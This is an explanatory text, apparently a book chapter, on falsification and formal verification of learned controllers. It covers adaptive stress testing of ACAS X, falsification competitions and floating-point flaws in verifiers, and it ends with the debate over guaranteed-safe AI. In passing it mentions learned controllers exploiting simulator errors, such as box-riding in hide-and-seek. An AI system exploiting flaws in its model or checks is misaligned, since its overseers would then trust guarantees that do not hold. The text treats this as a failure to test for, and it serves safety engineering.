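A trained controller may pass every test its engineers thought of and still fail after an unusual sequence of events, such as an impure batch of monomer followed by a sticking valve on a hot day. There are too many such sequences to try them all, so in falsification a computer searches for one that makes the system violate a stated requirement. The controller stays fixed while the search varies the conditions around it, such as the starting state, the disturbances, the sensor noise or the operators' commands. Falsification differs from training a policy to expose errors in the model, where the policy itself operates the plant.

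### Turning a requirement into a number

Most simulated runs of a good controller end safely, so a search that records only "safe" or "unsafe" has nothing to guide it. It needs a measure of how close each run came to a violation. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides one, called the robustness value. For the requirement that two vehicles always stay 50 metres apart, it is

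$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(\text{distance}(t)-50\big)$$

If the distances during a run are 80, 62, 47 and 55 metres, the margins are 30, 12, −3 and 5, so the robustness value is −3. A negative value means the run violated the requirement, and a positive value is the margin by which the run met it.

A few rules extend this to more complicated requirements. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "If A then B" means "not A, or B". Suppose a reactor must fall below 400 kelvin within ten minutes whenever it exceeds 400. If it is at 405 kelvin and its lowest temperature in the next ten minutes is 397, the value at that moment is the larger of −5 and 3, which is 3. The value for the whole run is the smallest value at any moment.

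*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a standard test problem, a simulated car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments in a 50-second run and the brake at three, and the simulator interpolates between them. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a robustness value of 0.42. Full throttle throughout gives −0.21, which is a violation. In the first run the car passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end, but this doesn't count because the search looks only for violations of the requirement as written.

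Taking the smaller of two margins can misdirect the search when the margins have different units. Suppose a requirement also limits engine speed to 4,750 revolutions per minute, and a run comes within 200 of that limit and within 30 of the limit on the car's speed. The robustness value is 30, so the search focuses on the car's speed, even though the engine is about 4 per cent below its limit and the car is 25 per cent below its own. Dividing each margin by its limit, or by the normal range of the quantity, reduces the problem.

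### The falsification loop

The search repeatedly chooses values for the conditions it may vary, runs the simulator with the controller in the loop and computes the robustness value. It uses earlier results to choose the next values. It stops when the robustness value is negative or when it has run the maximum number of simulations.

The robustness value is calculated using minima and maxima, which make it change abruptly as the conditions change, and it usually has many local low points. Engineers also often cannot access the simulator's internal equations. They therefore use optimisers that need only the value at each point, not its slope. A common one, simulated annealing, makes a small random change to the current conditions and always keeps the change if the robustness value falls. If the value rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature"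 that it gradually lowers. A rise of 0.5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at $T=1$ but less than 1 per cent at $T=0.1$. Accepting worse results early on helps the search escape from local low points.

Bayesian optimisation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow, because it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next simulation. Some tools train a fast approximation of the whole system, search it for failures, and check any they find on the original system. Random sampling is a useful comparison, because a more sophisticated search that does no better isn't worth the extra effort.

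### Preferring likely failures

Ordinary falsification treats all permitted conditions alike, so it may return a failure that nobody could prevent and that will almost never happen, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) treats the search as a reinforcement-learning task in which the learner chooses the disturbances. At each step, the learner receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends in a failure, the final reward is zero. If the run reaches its time limit without a failure, the learner receives a large penalty. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so if the steps are independent,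 the total reward for a failing run is the log-probability of the whole disturbance sequence.

Suppose one sequence leads to a failure with probability $10^{-5}$ and another with probability $10^{-8}$. Their total rewards are −11.5 and −18.4, so the search ranks the first higher, which is a thousand times as likely. The penalty for a run without a failure has to be large because safe sequences are usually more likely than failures. A safe sequence with probability 0.1 has a reward of −2.3 before the penalty. A penalty of 5 would lower that to −7.3, and the search would still rank it above both failures. In one example, Koren and colleagues use the search to push a cart while a neural network balances a pole on it, with a penalty of at least 10,000. They also suggest a further penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so that early in the search, runs that come closer to failure score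 higher.

For continuous disturbances such as a force, the search adds the logarithms of probability densities. The totals rank the sequences, but they aren't logarithms of probabilities. Even with true probabilities, the probability of the most likely failure sequence isn't the overall chance of failure. Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure sequence can be more likely than that one. This limits the probability of each sequence but not their total. A million distinct failure sequences with probability $10^{-8}$ each would add up to 1 per cent, a thousand times the probability of a single sequence at $10^{-5}$.

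### Testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

The best documented use of the method is on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System on large aircraft. Both systems track nearby aircraft and issue instructions to climb, descend or hold vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The designers of ACAS X computed its decision rules by optimising them against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, rather than by training a neural network. It is relevant here because optimisation against a model can produce rare failures in either case.

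*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched for near mid-air collisions, where two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (about 150 and 30 metres). Every aircraft in the simulated encounters carried the collision avoidance system. The simulated pilots flew according to a statistical model until they received an instruction. They then obeyed it perfectly after a delay, which was five seconds for the first instruction and three for later ones. The search controlled what the pilots did when they were not following an instruction.

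The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not read or set. Instead, they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the search could return to any earlier point by restarting the encounter and replaying the seeds that led there.

A method called Monte Carlo tree search chose the seeds. It builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of seeds. From a point $s$ that it has visited before, it follows the seed $x$ with the highest value of

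$$Q(s,x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after choosing that seed, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the point and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search has chosen the seed there. The second term is large for seeds the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. Since the number of possible seeds is enormous, the search adds new ones slowly. With Lee and colleagues' settings, a point has about 25 seeds after 100 visits. When the search reaches a new point, it completes the encounter with random seeds and uses the result to update the averages along the branch.

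Lee and colleagues also compared the two systems using differential stress testing, which runs two simulations side by side, one with each system. Both simulations use the same seeds, so the disturbances are the same until the systems' instructions make the aircraft fly differently. The reward rises when the system under test fails and falls when the other one does, so the search favors encounters in which only the system under test fails.

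| What the search looked for | Encounters searched | Encounters in which it found a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X fails, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

The aircraft started on courses likely to bring them together, and the search then chose the worst behaviour it could find, so the 18 and 25 per cent are not failure rates. In a separate comparison over millions of randomly sampled encounters, a near collision was 17 to 54 per cent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this, although the number of failures found also depends on how well the search works on each system.

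Many of the two-aircraft failures came from bad timing. In one, the first aircraft received an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the other. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, but a second delay followed, and the aircraft came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures needed steep turns combined with fast climbs, or a pilot who flew against the instruction before obeying it. Most of these sequences were extremely unlikely.

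The three-aircraft tests exposed a flaw in the design. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level and lets them go around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew that coordinating in pairs could cause this, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

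Lee and colleagues ran the tree search and plain random sampling for equal computing time on the same 100 two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more failures the longer it ran, while random sampling found none of the near collisions.

The differential tests also revealed a drawback in the design of ACAS X, which tends to alert later than TCAS. Alerting later avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Designers could make ACAS X alert earlier, but pilots would then get more alerts in ordinary traffic. The designers knowingly accepted this rare case, unlike one caused by an effect missing from the model. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X team, which used them to guide development and assess the remaining risk. The results also formed part of the certification case. RTCA, the American body that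 sets standards for aviation electronics, then accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

Differential testing is well suited to cases where a learned controller replaces an old one. Testers use the old controller as the baseline and search for disturbances that it can handle but the new one can't. If the reactor's new controller runs the tank at a higher concentration, a moderate loss of cooling may be enough to make only the new controller fail, as long as the simulator includes the gel effect.

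### Learning from weaker controllers

When failures are rare and nothing measures how close a run came to one, an optimiser searching for them has almost no information to work with. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got that information from earlier in training, when the controller was worse. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing. After 300,000 training trials, the finished controller fell about once in 110,000 trials. The half-trained versions fell far more often, and the training logs already recorded those falls.

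Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these logs to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure of the finished controller, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the controller failed. The median over five controllers was 33 trials, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. On a simulated driving task, the search took 5 trials, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, the expected time to a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The same predictor also reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate.

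The predictor can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as the finished controller fails in similar situations to a half-trained one. Suppose the half-trained controller falls in 10 per cent of trials from an awkward position and 1 per cent from an easy one. If the finished controller falls a thousand times less often from both, the awkward position is still the better one to test. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished controller fails in entirely new ways.

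That condition may not hold for model exploitation, which may appear only late in training, as box-riding did in the hide-and-seek experiment. A predictor of such failures needs data from controllers that were trained for longer than the one under test or have larger networks.

### Recent tools and a competition

Neural-network controllers also take longer to run than simple ones, which adds up over thousands of simulations. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called Synthify, which replaces the network during the search with a much faster program that imitates it using one or a few linear controllers. On eight control systems, Synthify found its first violation 12.8 times as fast on average as PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, and had an 83.5 per cent higher success rate for the same number of attempts. The imitation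 is least reliable in unusual situations, so an engineer should replay every violation with the real network before acting on it. The search may also miss failures that occur only with the real network.

An annual competition compares falsification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover eight tools. Each tool ran ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The table shows results for three of the tools and random sampling on four requirements. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learner to choose the inputs, ForeSee combines tree search with a numerical optimiser, and GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose them. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed in brackets by the average number of simulations in those trials.

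| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays below 50 for 8 seconds if engine speed stays low | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| Timed spacing rule for five cars in a line | 10 (37) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |
| Neural network settles a levitating magnet, looser tolerance | 4 (358) | Not tested | 5 (809) | 10 (170) |

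No tool was best on everything, and Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. The comparison is also uneven because some teams tuned their tools for each problem, and one wrote extra guidance for every requirement by studying how the model worked.

The language model solved the first problem in one simulation every time, presumably because its training data show that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster. A numerical optimiser has to find this relationship by running simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the same advantage by giving a language model the names of the inputs and outputs, the recorded signals and the moment at which each run came closest to a violation. Their tool needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements. These benchmarks have been public for years, so the model's training data may include discussions of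 them, and its advantage may be smaller on a plant with unfamiliar physics or uninformative signal names. Random sampling did better than GLLMPro on the spacing rule in the table, where the timing is intricate.

### Effects the simulator cannot produce

A simulator that leaves out the gel effect can't produce a gel-effect runaway, however long a search varies the feed purity and the cooling water. An engineer has to suspect the omission and give the search something to vary in its place. For example, the search could multiply the modelled reaction rate by a factor between 1 and 3 whenever the polymer concentration is high. If a factor of 1.2 is enough to cause a runaway, a small error in the model would be dangerous, and measuring the reaction rate in the laboratory becomes urgent.

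The simulator in the ACAS X tests modelled every sensor as noiseless and every pilot as perfectly obedient, so it could not show failures that depend on noise or disobedience. But it also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, which made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft look more likely than they are.

A falsification search is an optimiser, so it can exploit errors in the simulator just as training can. Lee and colleagues found one near collision that began from positions the aircraft might never reach in practice. In the competition, an independent checker could not confirm some violations reported by the tool FalCAuN. FalCAuN checks signals only at separate moments, so it can miss a required event that happens between two of them and report a violation. An engineer should replay each failure in a more accurate simulator before changing the controller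 or retraining it on the failure.

### Many copies of one failure

Once a search has found one way to break a system, small variations of it usually break the system too, and an optimiser tends to stay near that first failure. The problem is worst when a specification combines several requirements. Shi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 metres of the centre of the road. If the second requirement is much easier to violate, a search that combines both will keep finding cases where the car strays too far from the centre and may never test the heading.

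Synthify therefore works on one requirement at a time. It usually picks the one that looks most promising so far, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random. Shi and colleagues report that the violations it found covered 137.7 per cent more of the individual requirements than those PSY-TaLiRo found. Another approach is to drop each requirement once the search finds a violation of it.

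Duplicates also distort counts. In the differential tests of ACAS X, the search kept the ten best sequences from each encounter. The 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed came from 10 encounters, and the 39 in which only TCAS failed came from 22. TCAS therefore looks 39 per cent worse than ACAS X by number of sequences but more than twice as bad by number of encounters. Lee and colleagues sorted their failures into groups by hand, which is practical for a few dozen failures. The groups are more useful to a designer than the total because each may need a different repair.

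### Wrong probabilities for the disturbances

Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by their probability under a model of the disturbances, and an error in that model can place a serious failure below others that are actually less likely. A common error is to treat successive disturbances as independent. Suppose the reactor's feed is impure for one hour in a hundred, and ten impure hours in a row would cause a runaway. If the hours were independent, the probability of such a run starting at a given hour would be $10^{-20}$, with a natural log of −46, and the search would rank almost any other failure higher. But if the feed comes in ten-hour batches and one batch in a hundred is impure, the probability that a given batch causes a runaway is $10^{-2}$, with a log of only −4.6. The model of the disturbances has to include the batch, for instance as part of the simulator's state.

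A new controller can also change how often disturbances occur. An engineer may estimate the frequency of high production targets from records of the old controller, but operators may set such targets every day if the new one handles them well. Repeating the search with different assumed frequencies shows whether the ranking of failures depends on them. An ordinary falsification search, which ignores probabilities, can find severe failures that a wrong estimate ranked too low.

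### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search does not prove that a controller is safe. In the competition, random sampling ran up to 15,000 simulations over ten trials without getting the car above 120 in the first 20 seconds, although simply holding the accelerator down does so. In the ACAS X tests, the search found no near collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether those encounters were safe or the search had missed one. In 2026, no tool that attempted the competition's steam condenser, which is controlled by a recurrent neural network, found a violation. That result is equally consistent with a sound controller and with a failure that these tools are bad at finding.

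A statistical bound on how often a system fails can be wrong even when the search has found failures. One competition entry, Part-X, estimates the fraction of possible inputs that violate a requirement. For a rule about how long the car must stay in second gear, its lower and upper 95 per cent bounds were both zero on the version with fixed input formats. Yet Part-X had found violations in all ten trials, and random sampling needed only about 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs violate the rule. Part-X's bounds depend on a statistical model of how robustness varies between the sampled inputs, and that model can be wrong.

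Engineers can test the search by putting a known fault into the controller or the simulated plant. They might make the reactor controller respond to overheating two minutes late, but only at high concentration. If the search doesn't find that fault within its budget, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. Several faults of different kinds and sizes make a better test, because a search that quickly finds a slow valve may miss a fault that appears only when three unusual conditions occur in a particular order.

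## What a formal proof covers and what it leaves out

A falsification search tries one set of conditions at a time and can always miss a failure, whereas a formal proof covers every permitted condition at once. If the proof is correct, no disturbance within the stated limits can make the modelled plant violate the requirement. But the proof applies only to a model of the plant, the disturbances and the computer. If engineers prove a controller safe using the model they trained it on, the proof leaves out the same effects as the training did, including any that the controller has learned to exploit.

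### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

With a fixed controller, the closed loop's behaviour depends only on its starting state and the disturbances. In *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025) distinguish two ways to analyse such a loop by computer. One is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach, and check that none is unsafe. The other is to find a certificate, a function of the state whose properties rule out any path to an unsafe state.

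A simplified reactor with invented figures shows how both work. Let $x$ be the temperature in kelvin above its target. The reaction increases any deviation by 20 per cent at each step, the controller cools in proportion to the deviation, and a disturbance $w$ adds or removes at most 1 kelvin:

$$x_{k+1}=1.2\,x_k+u_k+w_k,\qquad u_k=-0.4\,x_k$$

Together these give $x_{k+1}=0.8\,x_k+w_k$. The reactor starts within 2 kelvin of the target and must always stay within 10.

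After one step the deviation is at most $0.8\times2+1=2.6$ kelvin, after two steps 3.08, and after three about 3.46. This bound keeps rising towards 5 but never passes it, so the deviation stays well below 10 kelvin.

It is rarely this easy to see where the limit settles. For a nonlinear plant with a neural-network controller, a tool usually computes the reachable set for a fixed number of steps, so the guarantee covers only those steps. The tool also has to replace the exact set with a larger one that is easier to compute. Suppose it bounds $1.2x$ and $-0.4x$ separately, ignoring that both contain the same $x$. Its limit is $2.4+0.8+1=4.2$ after one step and over 13 after three. The tool can't prove that the reactor is safe, even though it is. Better tools reduce this problem by carrying symbolic expressions from step to step instead of plain intervals.

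A barrier certificate is a function $B(x)$ that meets three conditions:

- $B(x)\le0$ at every permitted starting state.
- $B(x)>0$ at every unsafe state.
- If $B(x)\le0$ now, then $B\le0$ at the next step too, for every permitted disturbance.

The system starts where $B$ is zero or negative and can never leave that region, so it can never reach an unsafe state. For the reactor, $B(x)=x^2-25$ works. It is negative for deviations up to 2 and positive for deviations above 10. If the deviation is at most 5, the next one is at most $0.8\times5+1=5$. This check of a single step gives a guarantee for all time. (Engineers can also use a related function to restrict a controller's actions while it runs.)

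Finding a certificate for a complicated plant is much harder. According to Edwards and colleagues, the usual numerical methods are sensitive to small errors and generally unsound, so they may return a function that does not meet the conditions. They instead train a neural network to propose a certificate, then use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas, to look for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid, even if the training was unreliable. If it finds one, they can use it in training to improve the certificate or repair the controller. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the controller is unsafe.

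### What each proof assumes

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, point out that many proofs about neural-network controllers cover only the network's inputs and outputs, and that many of those covering the closed loop hold only for a limited time. The proofs also rest on different assumptions:

| Proof | What it establishes | Assumption about the plant | Assumption about disturbances | Usual assumption about the computer |
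|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Every input in a stated set leads to an acceptable output | None | Inputs stay in the stated set | Exact arithmetic |
| Reachable set over a fixed number of steps | The closed loop avoids unsafe states until then | The model holds in every state the loop reaches in that time | They stay within their limits until then | Exact arithmetic |
| Barrier certificate | The closed loop never enters an unsafe state | The model holds wherever $B\le0$ | They stay within their limits for ever | Exact arithmetic |

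Suppose the reactor model leaves out an effect that begins 4 kelvin above the target and makes the reaction increase deviations by 50 per cent per step, instead of the 20 per cent in the model. In the real control loop, each deviation above 4 kelvin then grows by 10 per cent before the disturbance is added. If the reactor starts 2 kelvin above the target and the disturbance is always 1 kelvin, the deviation passes 4 kelvin at the fifth step and 10 kelvin at the ninth. The proof's reasoning is correct, but its premise that the model describes the reactor is false.

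An engineer who suspected the effect could let the reaction in the model multiply a deviation by anything from 1.2 to 1.5. The old controller no longer passes, but a stronger one with $u_k=-0.7\,x_k$ does. The closed loop then multiplies each deviation by a factor between 0.5 and 0.8, and $x^2-25$ is still a valid certificate. The engineer can prove this without knowing the exact size of the effect, as long as the range contains it.

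Training makes such an omission more likely to matter. If a hotter reactor produces more, training tends to result in a controller that runs the reactor as hot as the proof allows, and the reactor may spend much of its time 4 or 5 kelvin above the target.

### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of binary digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the effect with a short sum:

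$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}$$

The exact value of $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 1, but a computer working from left to right in single precision gets 0. Single precision has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but not the next whole number, and the first sum is rounded back to $2^{24}$. In double precision, which has 53 significant digits, the computer gets 1. The order of operations also matters, because $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1 in either format.

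If a controller's program measured running time by adding 1 to a single-precision number every second, rounding would stop the count after $2^{24}$ seconds, or about 194 days, and no shorter test would reveal the fault.

Most rounding errors are far smaller than sensor noise and do no harm, but they can invalidate a proof when the safety margin is even smaller than the errors. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this for image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a network, to check whether changing an image's pixels, each by up to a set limit, could change the network's answer. Like many verifiers at the time, it did not model the network's rounding errors accurately.

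Jia and Rinard dimmed an image until the verifier only just certified it. Dimming it further by less than one part in ten million would have made the verifier reject it. They then found the permitted variation of the image that was closest to changing the network's answer, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors changed the answer. The verifier had wrongly certified that no such images existed. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so each one needed its own search.

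Rounding error determines the answer for very few images, but a search can find those images, much as training can find the few states where a plant model is wrong. These results come from a deliberate search for inputs to classifiers, so they don't show that controllers often meet such inputs in service. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the floating-point arithmetic of both the verifier and the network, or using quantised networks, whose simpler number formats avoid the problem.

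### The network in the proof and the network in use

A verifier can handle its own rounding errors correctly and still prove something about a different network from the one in use. Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, a mathematical function computed exactly, from the deployed network, which is what a particular computer calculates. The deployed network depends on the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. On parallel hardware the order can vary from run to run, so the same input may have several possible outputs, and a proof about the deployed network has to cover all of them.

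A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not make it practically sound, because it still analyses the theoretical network rather than the deployed one.

The sum above shows the difference. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation. If it evaluates $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$, both bounds are 1. A single-precision computer that keeps the original order, adding 1 before it subtracts $2^{24}$, outputs 0, which lies outside the bounds. If the verifier follows the same order, it rounds the first sum down to $2^{24}$ for the lower bound and up to $2^{24}+2$ for the upper bound. Its final bounds are 0 and 2, which contain the computer's answer.

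Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound when it follows the deployed network's fixed order of operations, precision and rounding rules, but not in general. They tested well-known verifiers on networks built for the purpose and found none practically sound. They don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they note that a deterministic environment is a great advantage. An engineer can often provide one by running the controller on a dedicated processor with compiled code that fixes the order of operations. The proof then applies only to that processor and that code, and must be checked again if either changes.

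### Control rules with no room for error

Teuber and colleagues show that even the tiniest error can break some control rules that have valid proofs. In their simplest example, a robot at distance $p$ from a wall chooses a speed $v$ towards it at least once every $T$ seconds. The rule allows any $v\ge0$ for which $Tv\le p$, so the robot can't go past the wall before its next choice. In exact arithmetic, this proves that the robot never crashes.

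When the robot touches the wall, however, the only permitted speed is exactly zero, and any forward error causes a collision. Stopping earlier only delays the collision. If the robot tries to stop a metre away but an error keeps it moving forward at a millimetre a second, it reaches the wall in under 17 minutes. It can't correct the error because the rule never lets it reverse.

The remedy is to let the robot reverse and to leave room for the error. If the speed may be wrong by up to $\delta$, the robot chooses a $v$, which may be negative, for which $p-T(v+\delta)\ge0$. Close to the wall, this makes it back away. Teuber and colleagues prove that a rule that allows reversing can keep the robot safe as long as $\delta$ is at most half its maximum speed. If there is a second wall behind the robot, the distance the error can add in one cycle, $\delta T$, must also be at most half the distance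 between the walls.

The general problem can be described as a game in which a "good Demon" chooses the control actions and a "bad Angel" chooses the errors in sensing, computing and actuation, and the environment's behavior. A rule is robust if the Demon can keep the system safe whatever the Angel does. This requires at least one safe choice in every state the system may reach. A particular controller must meet a stricter test, because the action it actually chooses must be safe for every permitted error.

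One of Teuber and colleagues' example controllers sets the speed to $v=M-100/(p+10)$. With $M=10$, the speed at the wall is zero, which is safe only if there are no errors. With $M=9.5$, it is −0.5, so the robot moves away from the wall. Suppose the measured distance and the speed can each be wrong by up to 0.25, and $T=1$. In the worst case at the wall, the robot measures a distance of 0.25, chooses a speed of about −0.256 and moves at about −0.006, which is still safe. Teuber and colleagues prove that this version is safe at every distance from 0 to 100.

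A proved margin also allows the controller to use faster arithmetic with fewer bits. A 32-bit version of this controller takes 68 processor cycles and has a rounding error of at most about 0.000005, far less than the permitted 0.25. A software tool found a version that uses at most 17 bits, takes 30 cycles and stays within the limit.

The same weakness appeared in an earlier proof for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car from hitting the one ahead or falling too far behind it. The rule allowed any acceleration as long as full braking afterwards would still avoid a crash. It had no margin for brakes even slightly weaker than the model assumed. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule, proved that it is safe even when there are errors, and then proved that an existing neural network with more than 12,000 parameters satisfies it. Allowing for errors increased the time to verify the network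 from about two minutes to nine.

A second cruise controller could only brake, hold or accelerate. Near the boundary between two choices, any error can make a controller like this switch from one to the other. The proof shows that the car stays safe even when such switches happen, for errors up to 0.01.

Teuber and colleagues also verified two networks from a vertical collision avoidance system for aircraft. The proof does not cover the whole system, because all of its networks combined are unsafe even in exact arithmetic.

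All these proofs depend on a model of the physical system. The cruise-control model lets the controller choose the relative acceleration of the two cars, which is valid only if the following car can compensate for whatever the car in front does. The method covers errors in sensing, computing and actuation. It covers a physical effect missing from the model only if an engineer suspects the effect and can treat it as one of those errors.

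### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. The world model should include every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

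They accept that any such model may be wrong, and want it to include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A system proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Even a very small $\varepsilon$ adds up over a long period. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the controller acts once a second, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 99.6 per cent for an hour but almost zero for a year. The real system may be much safer than the bound, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, but the proof doesn't establish that.

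For a learned controller, $\varepsilon$ also depends on which states the controller brings the plant into. Suppose the reactor model is wrong only in the gel-effect region, where the plant spent one hour in a million under the old controller and spends one hour in ten under the new one. With one-hour steps, the bound for a day is 99.998 per cent under the old controller and 8 per cent under the new one. Adding uncertainty to the model therefore works only if the uncertainty covers the states the new controller will reach.

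### The dispute about world models

Critics of the proposal, who don't object to proofs about software, doubt that anyone can model complex physical environments accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about what will happen in them. Predicting whether a new virus will harm people, for example, would require a model of the human body far beyond present science and detailed data about the state of the bodies the virus infects. Even with both, someone would have to confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

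Defenders answer that physicists know the laws governing almost everything at everyday scales, and that engineers have well-tested models and design rules for machines and structures. They also argue that engineers can design new systems to make proof easier, so nobody has to verify an arbitrary existing one. Critics reply that engineers' approximations are specific to each application and often rest on measurements, and that engineers add safety margins because they can't model everything.

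The defenders' argument is strongest for bounded plants, where engineers know the components and can control most of the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that engineers can build adequate models by hand when the environment is known or controllable, and cite aircraft controllers as an example. In a reactor, engineers can measure the reaction rate in thick polymer, put a range for it into the model, and use mechanical stops to keep the plant within that range. The critics are right that such a proof rests on measurements, because deriving the rate from fundamental physics is impractical, but a measured range with a margin can be enough.

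The critics' argument is strongest for open environments, such as a population exposed to a new organism or an economy full of AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write adequate models of these environments by hand, and suggest using machine learning to produce them. For human behaviour, they suggest proving that a system is safe for every behaviour in a set of possible ones. This avoids predicting what people will do, but if the set is wide enough to be realistic, there may be no useful system that is safe for all of it.

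Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a system can use an effect that nobody can describe. The evolved circuit that worked as a radio receiver, for example, depended on signals from nearby computers that nobody had modeled. Carrying out a plan also requires predicting only that plan's results, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant outcome. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to check, but they can still be false.

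Many safety-critical systems involve some things with limits that engineers can measure, such as a car's brakes, and others that are hard to bound, such as the behavior of other drivers. A proof can show that the car keeps a safe distance if the driver ahead brakes no harder than a stated limit. Engineers have to study traffic to find out whether drivers stay within that limit, because the proof only assumes that they do.

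### A change of direction at ARIA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. It originally planned to demonstrate quantitative guarantees in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has since dropped a planned second funding round for those applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, but the first-round projects will be completed.

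In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme changed direction because AI capabilities had advanced faster than he expected, which meant it needed to have an effect sooner, and because feedback comes much faster in information technology. The reason was not that modelling physical systems had proved impossible, so the change doesn't settle the dispute, but it does mean the programme will produce less evidence about physical plants than originally planned.

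There is already good evidence for verified software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann cites a US defence project in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The project shows that proofs can protect a vehicle's software, but it doesn't show that they can guarantee the vehicle will fly safely. Ammann still intends to extend the programme to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as its tools improve.

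Ammann expects that as computers produce and check more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. She also proposes checking during operation whether observations match the model. In the simplified reactor with the omitted effect, the temperature is about 4.0 kelvin above target at the fifth step. The model allows at most 4.2 at the sixth, but the real reactor reaches 5.4. The check would therefore reveal the false premise three steps before the temperature passes 10 kelvin above target.

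## Training a controller so that errors in the model are not rewarded

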